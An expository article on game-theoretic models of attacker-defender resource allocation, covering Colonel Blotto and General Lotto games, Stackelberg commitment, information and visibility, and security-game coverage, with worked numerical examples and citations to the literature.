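# Sequential and simultaneous game models of how attackers and defenders allocate resources

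## Order of moves and what each side can see

Attacker-defender allocation games are mathematical models of conflicts in which one side has to protect several things, the other tries to damage or capture them, and both have limited resources. Airport police with more terminals than dog teams face this problem, as does a software company with more flaws than engineers to fix them. Game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two main families of models for it. In a Colonel Blotto game, both sides divide their resources at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one side moves first, and the other sees that move before choosing its own.

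According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), the French mathematician Émile Borel formulated the first Blotto game in 1921, with equal budgets and three equally valued battlefields, and a 1950 memorandum by Gross and Wagner for the US Air Force introduced the name "Colonel Blotto". Stackelberg games go back to 1934, when the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described two competing firms, one of which sets its output before the other does.

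### Targets, budgets and payoffs

A *target* is anything that one side can attack and the other can defend, such as an airport terminal, a server or a section of coast. In the Blotto literature, targets are called battlefields. Each side has a *budget*, the total it can spend, and an *allocation*, the way it divides its resources among the targets. In Paarporn and Marden's version, a player with budget X chooses nonnegative amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ that add up to at most X. The opponent does the same with budget Y, and both sides agree on the value of each target. A side's *payoff* is the numerical score for that side's outcome in a model, and each side tries to maximize its own average payoff.

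A model also needs a rule for who wins a target. Under the *winner-takes-all rule*, the side that puts more resources on a target wins it. Paarporn and Marden award ties to one named player. Under the *proportional rule*, which economists also call a lottery contest or a Tullock contest, a side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the total effort spent there. If the defender has three units on a target and the attacker has one, the defender keeps the target under winner-takes-all and the attacker's unit is wasted. Under the proportional rule, the attacker has a one in four chance of winning, and an extra unit from either side changes the odds but doesn't guarantee a win. Knowing exactly where the opponent's resources are therefore tends to be more valuable under winner-takes-all, where a little extra effort can turn a sure loss into a sure win.

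In a *zero-sum game* one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Many models assume this because it makes the mathematics much easier, but real attackers and defenders often value things differently. An attacker may care about publicity or the cost of the attack, and the defender may care about neither. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues give an example in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* in which the attacker switches from a sensitive, well-covered target to one that matters little to the defender. Both sides end up better off, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

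### Moving first and being seen

A *pure strategy* is one definite plan, such as a single allocation. A *mixed strategy* is a random choice among allocations, each with a stated probability. A strategy is a *best reply* to an opponent's strategy if no alternative would do better against it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, and it is the usual solution when both sides move at once.

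When one side moves in view of the other, theorists call the side that moves first the *leader* and the other side the *follower*. The leader makes a *commitment*, a choice it cannot change after the follower has seen it. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will best-respond to it. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out that merely announcing a choice achieves nothing if the leader would profit from going back on it, because the follower will expect the leader to do so.

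In these models, what each side can see of the other's move matters more than who moves first. If the second mover cannot observe the first move, the game is strategically the same as a simultaneous one. For example, a guard takes up a post at midnight and a burglar arrives at four. If the burglar cannot find out where the guard stands, he faces the same choice, with the same possible results, as if both had acted at the same time.

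Game theorists represent what each player can see by drawing the game as a tree of moves and grouping its branching points into *information sets*. Bošanský and Čermák's *Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* defines an information set as a collection of points that the player about to move cannot tell apart. The player's plan must name one action for the whole set. A burglar who cannot see the guard has one information set, so he chooses one action. If he can see the guard, he has a separate information set for each post where the guard might stand, and his plan can contain a different action for each. Moving second changes a player's position only if he can see something of the first move, because that gives him more plans to choose from.

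People do not always behave as this equivalence predicts. In *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, Rapoport (1997) reported three experiments in which the order of play changed people's behaviour even though the games were strategically equivalent. The subjects played public goods, shared resource and coordination games, so the results are a reason for caution when applying the theory to people, but they are not evidence about how attackers and defenders behave.

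A player may know some things about an opponent and not others. In a RAND Corporation study of bombing and air defence, *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value* (1949), Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg assumed that each side knew the other's capacities but not its choice of strategy. A better-informed attacker might learn from weeks of watching patrols how likely the defender is to pick each allocation, but not know today's. The best-informed attacker sees today's allocation, which turns out to be very different from knowing only the odds.

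### One guard and two targets

A small example shows all of this in numbers. Target A is worth 2 and target B is worth 1. The defender has one guard, who can stand at A or at B, and the attacker can attack one target. If the target is guarded, the attack fails and the defender loses nothing. If it is unguarded, the defender loses the target's full value. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum. It is also a small Blotto game in which each side has one indivisible unit and ties go to the defender. The defender's losses are as follows.

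| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at B | 2 | 0 |

In the first case, the attacker sees where the guard stands. If the guard is at A, the attacker goes to B and the loss is 1. If the guard is at B, the attacker goes to A and the loss is 2. The defender can foresee both replies, so it posts the guard at A and accepts a loss of 1.

If both sides move at once, no pair of definite choices is stable. The attacker would choose B if the guard were known to be at A, the defender would move the guard to B if an attack were expected there, and so on. The defender therefore has to randomise. Let p be the probability that the guard is at A. An attack on A succeeds with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is 2(1 − p). An attack on B succeeds whenever the guard is at A, so its expected loss is p. The attacker will choose the target with the larger expected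 loss, and the defender wants to make that loss as small as possible. Raising p lowers the loss at A and raises the loss at B, so the best p makes them equal. Setting 2(1 − p) = p gives p = 2/3 and an expected loss of 2/3.

The attacker's side of the calculation gives the same figure. Let q be the probability of an attack on A. The expected loss is 1 − q with the guard at A and 2q with the guard at B. These are equal at q = 1/3, where both are 2/3. The defender cannot reduce the loss below 2/3 against this lottery, and the attacker cannot raise it above 2/3 against the defender's, so the two lotteries form a Nash equilibrium. The attacker goes for B, the less valuable target, two times out of three, while the guard is usually at A.

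This calculation holds even if the attacker knows the defender's probabilities. If the defender publicly commits to p = 2/3 but draws the guard's post afresh each night and keeps the result hidden, the attacker still gets 2/3 from either target. If the attacker sees the result of the draw, he attacks whichever target is open. The defender then loses 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, an average of 4/3, which is worse than leaving the guard permanently at A. Conitzer states the general principle that committing to a mixed strategy is not the same as randomising over which pure strategy to commit to, because in the latter case the follower sees the outcome of the lottery before moving.

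In the reverse order, the attacker commits to a target and the defender sees this in time to respond. The defender sends the guard to that target, and the loss is 0.

The three results are 0, 2/3 and 1, and they stand in this order for a general reason. Write L(d, a) for the defender's loss when the defender chooses allocation d and the attacker chooses allocation a. Then

max over a of min over d of L(d, a) ≤ value ≤ min over d of max over a of L(d, a).

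The left-hand side is the *maximin*, the most the attacker can secure with a definite choice that the defender sees before responding. The right-hand side is the *minimax*, the least loss the defender can secure with a definite choice that the attacker sees before responding. The *value* in the middle is the expected loss when both may use lotteries and neither sees the other's draw. Each inequality holds because a lottery may put all its probability on a single allocation, so a side that can randomise can always reproduce its best definite choice and may do better. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the attacker's best lottery and the defender's best lottery guarantee the same value. If target B were worth nothing, the gaps would vanish, because the guard would stand at A under every order of moves and all three figures would be 0.

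In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) study an intruder who works through a computer network towards a critical asset while the defender places a fixed number of detectors. The defender always moves first, and the variants differ only in whether the intruder sees the detectors exactly, holds a probabilistic belief about them, or sees nothing. Kouam and Rass call the last case "simultaneous move", which agrees with the principle above. However, their blind intruder assumes that every placement is equally likely, and their defender never randomises because, they argue, organisations find randomised responses hard to carry out. Under those two assumptions in the guard game, the attacker expects 1 from A and 1/2 from B, so he always attacks A. A defender who knows this guards A and loses 0, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium.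 The defender's gain from facing a blind attacker instead of a sighted one in such a model therefore combines the benefit of secrecy with the benefit of a naive opponent, and the second may be larger.

### Why leading with a lottery does not hurt

In the guard game, a defender who had to commit to one post did worse than in the simultaneous game, while one who could commit to a lottery over posts did equally well. Outside zero-sum games, a leader who can commit to a lottery can do strictly better than in the simultaneous game. Conitzer shows this with the following game, as do Korzhyk and colleagues. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

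| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, Up is better for the row player whatever the column player does. The column player knows this and chooses Left, so the row player gets 1. If the row player can commit to Down, the column player prefers Right and the row player gets 2. The row player does better still by committing to a lottery that plays Down with probability 0.51. The column player then expects 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, and so chooses Right, which gives the row player an average of 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

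If the leader plays Down with probability 0.501, it gets 2.499, and its payoff approaches 2.5 as that probability falls towards one half. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent between the columns, and the leader gets 2.5 if the follower chooses Right but only 0.5 if it chooses Left. The usual convention is that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and theorists call the resulting solution a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. Without this convention the leader would have no best commitment, because it could always do slightly better by moving closer to one half. The convention need not imply goodwill from an enemy, since, as Korzhyk and colleagues note, the leader can generally shift the probabilities a little to make the desired reply strictly best. In a zero-sum game the convention makes no difference, because replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally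 bad for the defender.

Given the convention that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, a leader who may commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If the leader commits to its own part of such an equilibrium, the follower's part is still a best reply. The follower may pick a different best reply, but only one that the leader likes at least as much. The leader therefore gets at least its Nash payoff, and some other commitment may give it more. A leader restricted to pure strategies has no such guarantee, because its equilibrium strategy may be mixed. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a leader who commits to rock loses to paper.

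Without the convention, the leader's possible payoffs can form an interval instead of a single number, but von Stengel and Zamir showed in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) that this interval is still at least as good for the leader as the set of the leader's Nash payoffs. The number of players matters more than the convention. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, so the result can't be assumed to hold for a defender facing several independent attackers.

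A defender who moves first must know the attacker's payoffs to find the best commitment, whereas the attacker need only observe that commitment and respond. In the simultaneous game, the attacker must infer the defender's randomized strategy, which requires knowing the defender's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues regard this assumption as harder to justify in practice. They also consider a defender who does not know whether anyone is watching, as with undercover officers, a case for which the theory of security games has a partial answer.

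### Answering a probe

In the models so far, each side moves once. Real attackers test a defence before they attack in earnest, and real defenders change the defence when they notice. Bošanský and Čermák remarked that in most applications of Stackelberg equilibrium, the players could not observe and react to each other during play. A *probe* is a first attack or test that the defender can observe before the attacker is finished. A *binding probe* commits the attacker to the target probed. A *patch* is a change the defender makes to the defence in response to an observed probe or attack.

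A defender who can patch is partly a leader, because the attacker can see its capacity to repair before acting, and partly a follower, because each repair responds to events. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models such a defender. The defender first commits money to automated testing, human testers and incident response. The attacker observes this and decides how much effort to put into searching for a way in. The two then race to find the same opening, and if the defender finds it first, the opportunity closes without harm.

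In the guard game, a defender who answers a binding probe loses 0, the best result in the table. If the probe binds neither player, the attacker can rattle the door at B to draw away a guard who runs to every noise, then walk into A and take 2. That is more than the defender lost under any of the three orders of play. A shrewder guard would sometimes stay put, but how often depends on what the attacker can see of the guard's response. These cases don't settle whether being able to answer a probe helps or hurts the defender.

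## Simultaneous allocation in Colonel Blotto games

The guard game was a Blotto game in which each side had one indivisible unit. In the standard version, each side divides a budget among n targets under the winner-takes-all rule. Unused resources have no value, so both sides allocate their entire budgets.

Each side wants to win a target narrowly or lose it without allocating anything to it. An attacker who puts 3 units on a target that the defender holds with 1 wastes almost 2 of them, and a defender who puts 3 units on a target that nobody attacks wastes all 3.

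### Why no fixed allocation is stable

Let X_A be the budget of the weaker side and X_B the budget of the stronger side. If X_B is more than n times X_A, the stronger side can put more than X_A on each of the n targets and win them all.

Suppose instead that X_A < X_B < nX_A. Any fixed allocation by the stronger side puts at most X_B/n on some target. That is less than X_A, so the weaker side could win that target if it knew the allocation. If the stronger side knew the weaker side's allocation, it could slightly exceed it on every target and win them all. Two fixed allocations that were best replies to each other would therefore have to give the weaker side at least one target and the stronger side all of them, so no such pair exists.

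When budgets are equal and there are three or more targets, any Nash equilibrium must again be in mixed strategies. If either side knew the other's allocation, it could abandon the target where the other had put the most and use the resources this frees to win all the rest. The two sides cannot both win all but one target, so for any pair of fixed allocations, at least one side could do better by changing its own.

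### Roberson's solution

Finding those mixed strategies took most of a century. Borel and Ville solved the case of three equal targets and equal budgets in 1938. Gross and Wagner extended this to any number of targets in 1950 and solved the case of unequal budgets on two targets. In 2006, Brian Roberson published the first solution for unequal budgets on three or more targets.

*The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2010) sets out a simplification that makes the solution manageable. A side's total is the sum of what it wins on each target, and its chance of winning a target depends only on the amounts placed there. Payoffs therefore depend on each side's *marginal distribution* on each target, meaning the probabilities of the various amounts it might put there, regardless of what it does elsewhere. How a side combines amounts across targets matters only because they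 have to add up to the budget.

For n equal targets and a budget ratio X_A/X_B between 2/n and 1, the marginal distributions are as follows.

- The stronger side puts on each target an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 2X_B/n.
- The weaker side puts nothing on a target with probability 1 − X_A/X_B. Otherwise it draws an amount from the same range as the stronger side.

The stronger side then spends X_B/n per target on average and the weaker side X_A/n, as their budgets require. The weaker side contests a target with probability X_A/X_B, and when it does, it wins half the time, because both amounts come from the same uniform range. Its expected share of the targets is therefore

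X_A / (2X_B).

This is an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its plan. Against a uniform draw between 0 and 2X_B/n, the weaker side wins a target with probability nx/(2X_B) if it allocates x, until x reaches the top of the range. Each unit up to that point adds the same amount to the chance of winning, whichever target receives it. The weaker side's whole budget therefore yields nX_A/(2X_B) expected wins however it splits it, or fewer if it puts more than 2X_B/n on any target. The stronger side wins every target that the weaker side has abandoned, and on the others each of its units likewise adds a constant amount to its chance of winning.

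The simpler formula requires a budget ratio X_A/X_B of at least 2/n because the weaker side must sometimes put nearly 2X_B/n on a single target, and its whole budget is X_A. When the ratio is between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, the weaker side's share drops to 2/n − 2X_B/(n²X_A). With ten targets and a ratio of one sixth, for example, the share is 8% instead of the 8.3% that the simpler formula would give.

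The remaining step is to find lotteries over whole allocations that have these marginal distributions and always exhaust the budget. With three targets and a budget of 3 on each side, a player can draw a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and place t, 1 + t and 2 − 2t on the targets in random order. The amounts always add up to 3, and the amount on any given target is uniform between 0 and 2. Many lotteries meet both conditions. In *Two notes on the blotto game*, Weinstein found one that, like this one, varies along a single dimension, and noted that all the classic examples needed two.

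In a game with ten targets, the defender has 10 units and the attacker has 5. The defender can group the targets in pairs, draw a number u between 0 and 2 for each pair, and put u on one target and 2 − u on the other. The attacker can pick five targets at random, then use the three-target method on three of them and the pair method on the other two. Both lotteries have Roberson's marginal distributions. On average, the attacker wins one quarter of the targets, or 2.5.

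An attacker who places all his units at once learns nothing from the pairing, but if he could inspect one target of a pair first, he would know exactly what the other held. Blotto lotteries that are equally good in the simultaneous game can therefore perform very differently once the attacker can probe.

### Targets of different value

*The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game* (Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry) extends Roberson's solution to targets of different value. The top of the allocation range for each target becomes proportional to the target's value, so both sides spend more on average on more valuable targets. The weaker side's expected share of the total value is still X_A/(2X_B). The proof needs at least three targets of each value, and more if the budgets are very unequal, because it gives each group of equal-value targets a fixed part of the budget and then uses Roberson's lottery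 within the group. It therefore does not cover a defender with one highly valuable asset and many minor ones.

Roberson and Kvasov connect these results to the *all-pay auction*, in which all bidders pay their bids whether they win or not. Similarly, a unit allocated to one target is no longer available for the others, whether or not that side wins the target. Each target is therefore like a separate all-pay auction between the two sides, and economists already knew that bidders in such auctions should draw their bids at random from a uniform distribution.

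### Budgets that hold only on average

Most recent work uses a variant called the *General Lotto game*. It differs from Blotto only in its budget rule, which lets a side exceed its budget in some draws as long as its average allocation stays within it. The amounts on different targets no longer have to add up to a fixed total, so each target can be solved separately. The weaker side's equilibrium share is X_A/(2X_B) for every budget ratio, regardless of the number of targets or their individual values.

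Paarporn and Marden compare General Lotto with the original Colonel Blotto game. With equal targets, the two games give identical payoffs in the range where Roberson's simple formula holds. Outside that range, the weaker side does better in General Lotto because it can hold back resources for an occasional large effort. The difference shrinks with more targets, and they regard the approximation as accurate from about ten targets.

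An average budget is realistic for resources such as overtime hours or cloud computing, which a defender can use more of one week and less of the next, but not for a police force with six dog teams, which can never send out seven. This difference affects several of the results below.

### Computing solutions in whole units

Dog teams also cannot be split, and no general formula exists for indivisible units. A defender with 100 units and ten targets has more than four trillion possible allocations, too many to list in a table and solve directly. In 2019, Ahmadinejad and colleagues found the first method whose running time grows polynomially with the number of units and targets, and in 2023 Behnezhad and colleagues published a much faster one. The faster method treats a mixed strategy as a flow through a network. Each layer stands for a target, each point in a layer for the number of units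 left to allocate, and the flow between two points for the probability of allocating the difference. This works because payoffs depend only on the marginal distributions, which the network records while keeping every allocation within the number of units available.

*Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (Kaźmierowski, 2025) extends the method to players who pay for the resources they use. A firm keeps any part of its security budget it doesn't spend, and both sides can save money at once, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Kaźmierowski restores the zero-sum property by adding each side's costs to the other side's payoff. This doesn't change either side's incentives, because neither can influence the other's spending. The resulting game is equivalent to an ordinary Blotto game with one more target, which in effect holds each side's unspent resources. Assuming that resources are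 worthless outside the contest is therefore less restrictive than it seems, at least for computing equilibria.

### What being seen costs

So far, neither side has seen any of the other's allocation. Now suppose that one side's actual allocation is visible before the other side moves.

Suppose two sides with budgets of 3 units each compete for three equal targets. In simultaneous play, each side expects to win 1.5 targets. If one side moves first and its allocation is visible, it wins only 1. The leader's most heavily defended target holds at least 1 unit, so its other two hold at most 2 units between them. The follower can win those two with its 3 units, but would need more than 3 to win all three. This assumes that ties do not go to the follower, who could otherwise copy the leader's allocation and win everything. The tie rule can therefore matter a lot when an allocation is visible, but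 it seldom matters in simultaneous play, as Roberson noted according to *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024).

In the game with ten targets, the attacker has half the defender's budget and wins 2.5 targets on average when both sides move at once. If the defender visibly puts 1 unit on each target, the attacker needs slightly more than 1 unit per win, so his 5 units win four targets, or five if ties go to him. The defender has no better visible allocation. In any uneven split, the five most lightly defended targets together hold less than 5 units, so the attacker can win at least five even if he loses ties.

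As in the guard game, the defender loses nothing by publishing its lottery if it keeps the draw hidden. The attacker would then know that x units win a target with probability x/2, for any x up to 2, but he would still win at most 2.5 targets on average, however he divided his 5 units.

Publishing the draw is far more harmful. In each pair, one target holds u and the other 2 − u, so one of them holds at most 1 unit. The attacker can take the lighter target in all five pairs and usually has enough left for one or two of the heavier ones. He takes six or seven targets in about 99 draws out of 100, and never fewer than five. The uneven amounts protect the defender only while they are hidden, because an attacker who sees them can pick the lightly defended targets. A defender who cannot keep its allocation secret is better off with the even split.

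Paarporn and Marden give the corresponding result for General Lotto. If the attacker has the smaller budget and can see all the defender's resources, its share of the total value equals the ratio of its budget to the defender's. If the resources are hidden, its share is half that ratio. With ten targets and hard budgets, making the resources visible raises the attacker's share from 2.5 targets to 4 instead of doubling it to 5, only because the attacker must slightly exceed the defender on each target.

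Their formula also covers a defender who places some resources in public, where they must stay, and allocates the rest in secret at the same time as the attacker moves. The best public placement is in proportion to the targets' values. Take a defender with a total budget of 2 and an attacker with 1. The defender keeps 75% of the value if everything is hidden and 50% if everything is visible. With half its budget visible it keeps 73%, and with nine tenths visible it still keeps 65%. A small hidden reserve recovers more than half of what visibility costs, because the attacker can no longer be sure that slightly exceeding the visible amount will be enough. (Holding resources back until the attacker has shown his hand is a different choice, which comes up later with probes.)

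The rule that a defender loses nothing by publishing its lottery has an exception. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) studies versions in which the two sides play a further game on each target after allocating their resources. In some of them, the defender's score is the expected result on its worst target instead of the total over all targets. The paper proves that with this score, a Nash equilibrium may not exist when both sides allocate indivisible units.

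The minimax theorem does not apply to a variant of the guard game in which the two targets are equally valuable and the defender's score is the probability that the more endangered target survives. If the defender publishes a fifty-fifty lottery for its guard, the attacker attacks A, which survives half the time, so the score is 1/2. If the attacker has to publish his lottery first, his best choice is also fifty-fifty, and the defender answers with a fifty-fifty guard. Each target is then attacked and unguarded with probability 1/4, so the score is 3/4. Each side does better by going second, even though both may randomise. The theorem fails because the score is the lowest of several averages, and an attacker who randomises spreads the damage between the targets. Afiouni and colleagues found that an equilibrium does exist, and is quick to compute, when only the defender has units to allocate.

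### Announcing resources on one target

Revealing an entire allocation puts a side at a disadvantage. In *When showing your hand pays off*, Chandan, Paarporn and Marden (2020) used a three-stage game to study whether the weaker side might gain by announcing what it will put on one target and keeping the rest hidden.

1. The weaker side may place a binding, public amount t on one target.
2. The opponent either matches t and wins that target, or withdraws and loses it.
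3. Both sides play a General Lotto game over the remaining targets with whatever they have left.

With two players, the weaker side never gains by announcing that it has committed t units to a target. If the opponent matches the commitment, the weaker side loses both the target and the t units. The opponent withdraws only from targets of fairly low value to which the weaker side has committed a lot, and winning such a target does not make up for the resources spent on it. Chandan and colleagues point out that this result does not follow from the minimax theorem, because the announcement also restricts the opponent, who can no longer randomise on that target.

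The exception needs a third player. Players 1 and 2 each defend their own set of targets, or front, against a common adversary, who has a budget of 1 to divide between the two fronts. Players 1 and 2 have budgets X₁ and X₂, both below 1. Their fronts have total values φ₁ and φ₂. Player 1 may announce an amount on one of its own targets, worth v. The adversary then decides whether to match it and how to split his forces. Chandan and colleagues show that player 1 can gain by announcing

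t* = X₁ − X₂(φ₁ − v)/φ₂,

or, to be exact, slightly less than this. The amount must be positive, and the following conditions must hold. Without the announcement, the adversary would have outspent player 1 on its front. After it, he prefers to outspend player 2. The announced target must also be worth matching, which requires v to be at least t*φ₂/(2X₂), roughly what the adversary could have won on player 2's front with the same units. Finally, player 1's gain on its remaining targets must exceed the loss of the announced one.

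For example, let player 1 have a budget of 0.95 and targets worth 1.5 in total, one of which is worth 0.5. Let player 2 have a budget of 0.8 and targets worth 1 in total. If neither player announces an allocation, the adversary sends its whole budget against player 1, who keeps targets worth about 0.71. If player 1 announces that it will put just under 0.15 on the target worth 0.5, the adversary matches that amount and takes the target. Each player then has about 0.8 units to defend targets worth 1, but player 2 has very slightly less. The adversary therefore sends about 0.8 units against player 2 and 0.05 against player 1, who keeps targets worth about 0.97. Player 2 loses about half of its value, whereas it would not have been attacked without the announcement.

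The same formulas show that the announced units add little to player 1's gain, since player 1 would still end up with about 0.93 if it surrendered the target and kept all its resources. More generally, Paarporn and Marden report that a player who shares an adversary with another player can gain by giving up targets, but never by throwing away resources. Player 1 gains by making itself less attractive to the adversary than its neighbour, which doesn't help a defender responsible for both fronts.

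A follow-up by Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021), *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games*, returned to two players and let either side make the announcement. When both sides value the targets alike, only the stronger side can gain by announcing. It has to place more than the opponent's entire budget on the announced target, which forces the opponent to withdraw from it, and that target has to be a large part of the total value. A side with 1.5 times the opponent's budget needs a target worth more than 5/9 of the total. If the target is worth 60%, the stronger side wins it and expects a quarter of the remaining 40%, for a total of 70%, compared with 67% in ordinary General Lotto.

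Part of this advantage seems to come from using General Lotto as the baseline, where the weaker side can occasionally allocate more than its budget to the big target. The announcement stage removes that option. If budgets were hard limits, the stronger side could allocate the same amount to the target in secret, and the opponent would still have too few resources to win it.

If the two sides in the two-player game value the targets differently, the weaker side can gain by announcing resources on the target it values most. The opponent, which values another target more, then doesn't compete for that one. Such games often have several equilibria, and the announcement mainly protects the weaker side from those that are worse for it. In the case that Paarporn and colleagues plot, announcing can improve on the second-best equilibrium by up to 20%, but it usually improves on the best by no more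 than 1%.

### When the attacker needs only one target

Adding up the values of the targets makes sense for warehouses or oil wells, but it may not for a computer network, since a single way in can be enough for an attacker to compromise it. Clark and Konrad introduced this case to Blotto games in 2007. In their model, the defender has to win every target and the attacker only one, which economists call *weakest link against best shot*.

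Paarporn and Marden solve the General Lotto version, in which the defender has budget X, the attacker has budget Y, and there are n targets. The defender keeps the system secure with probability X/(2nY) if X is less than nY, and with probability 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise. These are the ordinary General Lotto payoffs against an attacker with n times the budget. In equilibrium, the attacker puts everything on one target chosen at random. The defender cannot tell which, so it draws a single random amount and puts that amount on every target, which uses n units of its budget for each unit of protection.

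If a defender with 10 units faces an attacker with 5 across ten targets, the defender has a 10% chance of staying secure. It would need 50 units for an even chance. With the original budgets, the defender keeps 75% of the total value when the values of the targets are added together instead.

That last figure depends on the attacker's budget being an average, which lets the attacker in General Lotto sometimes spend 10 units by spending less at other times. If the attacker could never spend more than 5, a defender with slightly more than 50 could put more than 5 on every target and be safe. So although the approximation works well for ten additive targets, it is much too pessimistic for a well-funded defender who has to hold all ten against an attacker with a fixed limit.

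Clark and Konrad assumed that the attacker strikes all targets at once. Baba (2012), in *A Note on a Comparison of Simultaneous and Sequential Colonel Blotto Games*, let the attacker choose between this and attacking in two stages, and found that in equilibrium he attacks one target after another. This is probably because an attacker who needs only one success can stop once he has it and save his remaining resources, whereas one who strikes everywhere at once has already committed resources to every target.

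Baba also had people play both games in a laboratory. Both sides invested more than the theory predicts, and the amounts varied widely. In the simultaneous game, attackers put everything on one target 30% of the time, and defenders invested nothing 11% of the time. In the sequential game, both sides invested more in the first period than in the second, which also contradicts the theory. In Paarporn and Marden's solution, the attacker should attack a single target, so part of the gap between theory and behavior may depend on which version of the contest one takes as the standard.

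The frequency of wins matched the prediction in the simultaneous games but fell below it in the sequential ones. Baba attributes most of the apparently irrational play to reasonable responses to opponents who were also playing irrationally. This evidence suggests that a defender who relies on equilibrium strategies against human attackers would predict how often it will lose a simultaneous contest more accurately than where the attackers will put their resources.

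## A defender who commits in view of the attacker

When an attacker can watch airport police patrols for weeks, the police are Stackelberg leaders. They commit to the probabilities with which they choose each patrol, but keep each day's choice secret. Korzhyk and colleagues analysed a broad class of such situations, known as *security games*, and asked how far the defender's best strategy depends on whether an attacker is watching.

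### Covered and uncovered targets

The defender in a security game has a fixed number of resources, such as dog teams or patrol cars, and a target is *covered* if at least one of them protects it. The attacker chooses one target and gets U_u if it is uncovered or a smaller amount, U_c, if it is covered. Both amounts can vary by target. The defender also has two payoffs for each target, and the payoff from an attack is always higher if the target is covered. The two sides' payoffs are otherwise unrestricted, so the game need not be zero-sum.

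A defender's lottery may range over thousands of duty rosters, but average payoffs depend only on the *coverage probability* c_i of each target i, the chance that it is covered when the attack comes. Attacking target i gives the attacker an average of c_iU_c + (1 − c_i)U_u. Let E* be the lowest level to which the defender can hold the attacker's best average payoff. If every resource can cover any one target, the defender reaches this level by making all the targets it covers equally attractive. Setting the attacker's average payoff at target i equal to E* and solving for c_i gives

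c_i = (U_u − E*) / (U_u − U_c).

This applies to targets where U_u is at least E*. The defender leaves the others uncovered, because the attacker would do better elsewhere even if they were unguarded. To find E*, the defender starts from a high value and lowers it until the coverage probabilities use up the defender's resources.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets and one resource.

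| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker (uncovered, covered) | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Defender (uncovered, covered) | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |

With E* = 2, the formula gives coverage of (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2 for targets 1 and 2, and (2 − 2)/(2 − 0) = 0 for target 3. These add up to 1, so they use the defender's one resource fully. The defender never covers target 3, even though an attack there would do it as much harm as an attack on either of the others. The attacker's expected payoff is 2 at every target, so he has no reason to prefer the open one. To break this tie, the defender can cover target 3 one day in a hundred, which makes it strictly worse for the attacker than the other targets and takes very little coverage from them.

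The defender's payoffs do not appear in the formula, so coverage goes to the targets that attract the attacker, even if the defender cares more about others. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, derived similar expressions for tanks under drone attack. Their expressions make every tank equally attractive to the attacker, which is possible only if the payoffs satisfy certain constraints. Leaving some targets uncovered removes the need for those constraints.

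### Dividing the defence instead of randomising

A dog team can't be split between terminals, so its commander has to randomise, but a defender who buys fences and cameras can spend some money at every site. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studied a defender who divides limited resources over several sites before the attacker decides where to strike. He found that the game always has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises. The defender chooses the same allocation in every equilibrium, and the attacker's reply is almost always unique. The defender keeps the attacker's best payoff as low as possible, as in Korzhyk and colleagues' formula, even though the game need not be zero-sum.

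Dividing a defence can reduce the expected loss as much as randomising it. Suppose the defender in the guard game has a budget of 1 instead of a guard, and spending x on a target lowers an attacker's chance of success there to 1 − x. If the defender spends 2/3 on target A and 1/3 on target B, the expected loss is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from an attack on A and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from an attack on B, the same as when a lottery decides the guard's post. However, the lottery works only while the draw stays secret, and the divided budget doesn't depend on secrecy because it involves no draw.

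The two methods give equal results here because each unit of money lowers an attack's chance of success by the same amount. If the first units lower it more than later ones, dividing is better. For example, if spending x lowers the chance of success to (1 − x)², the best division puts about 0.59 on A and the loss falls to 0.34. Under the winner-takes-all rule, dividing is worse, as in the Blotto game with visible allocations. Powell's result therefore applies to defences that make success less likely at any level of spending, not to contests in which the larger force always wins.

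*A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* extends this kind of model to a defender who does not know how much the attacker values each site. The attacker still sees the whole allocation, and the equilibrium is still essentially unique.

### Why the same strategy can serve in both games

A police force rarely knows whether an attacker has studied its patrols. It should play its Stackelberg strategy if he has, but a Nash strategy seems more appropriate if he has not, and in general the two can differ. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in many security games every Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, so the defender does not have to choose between them.

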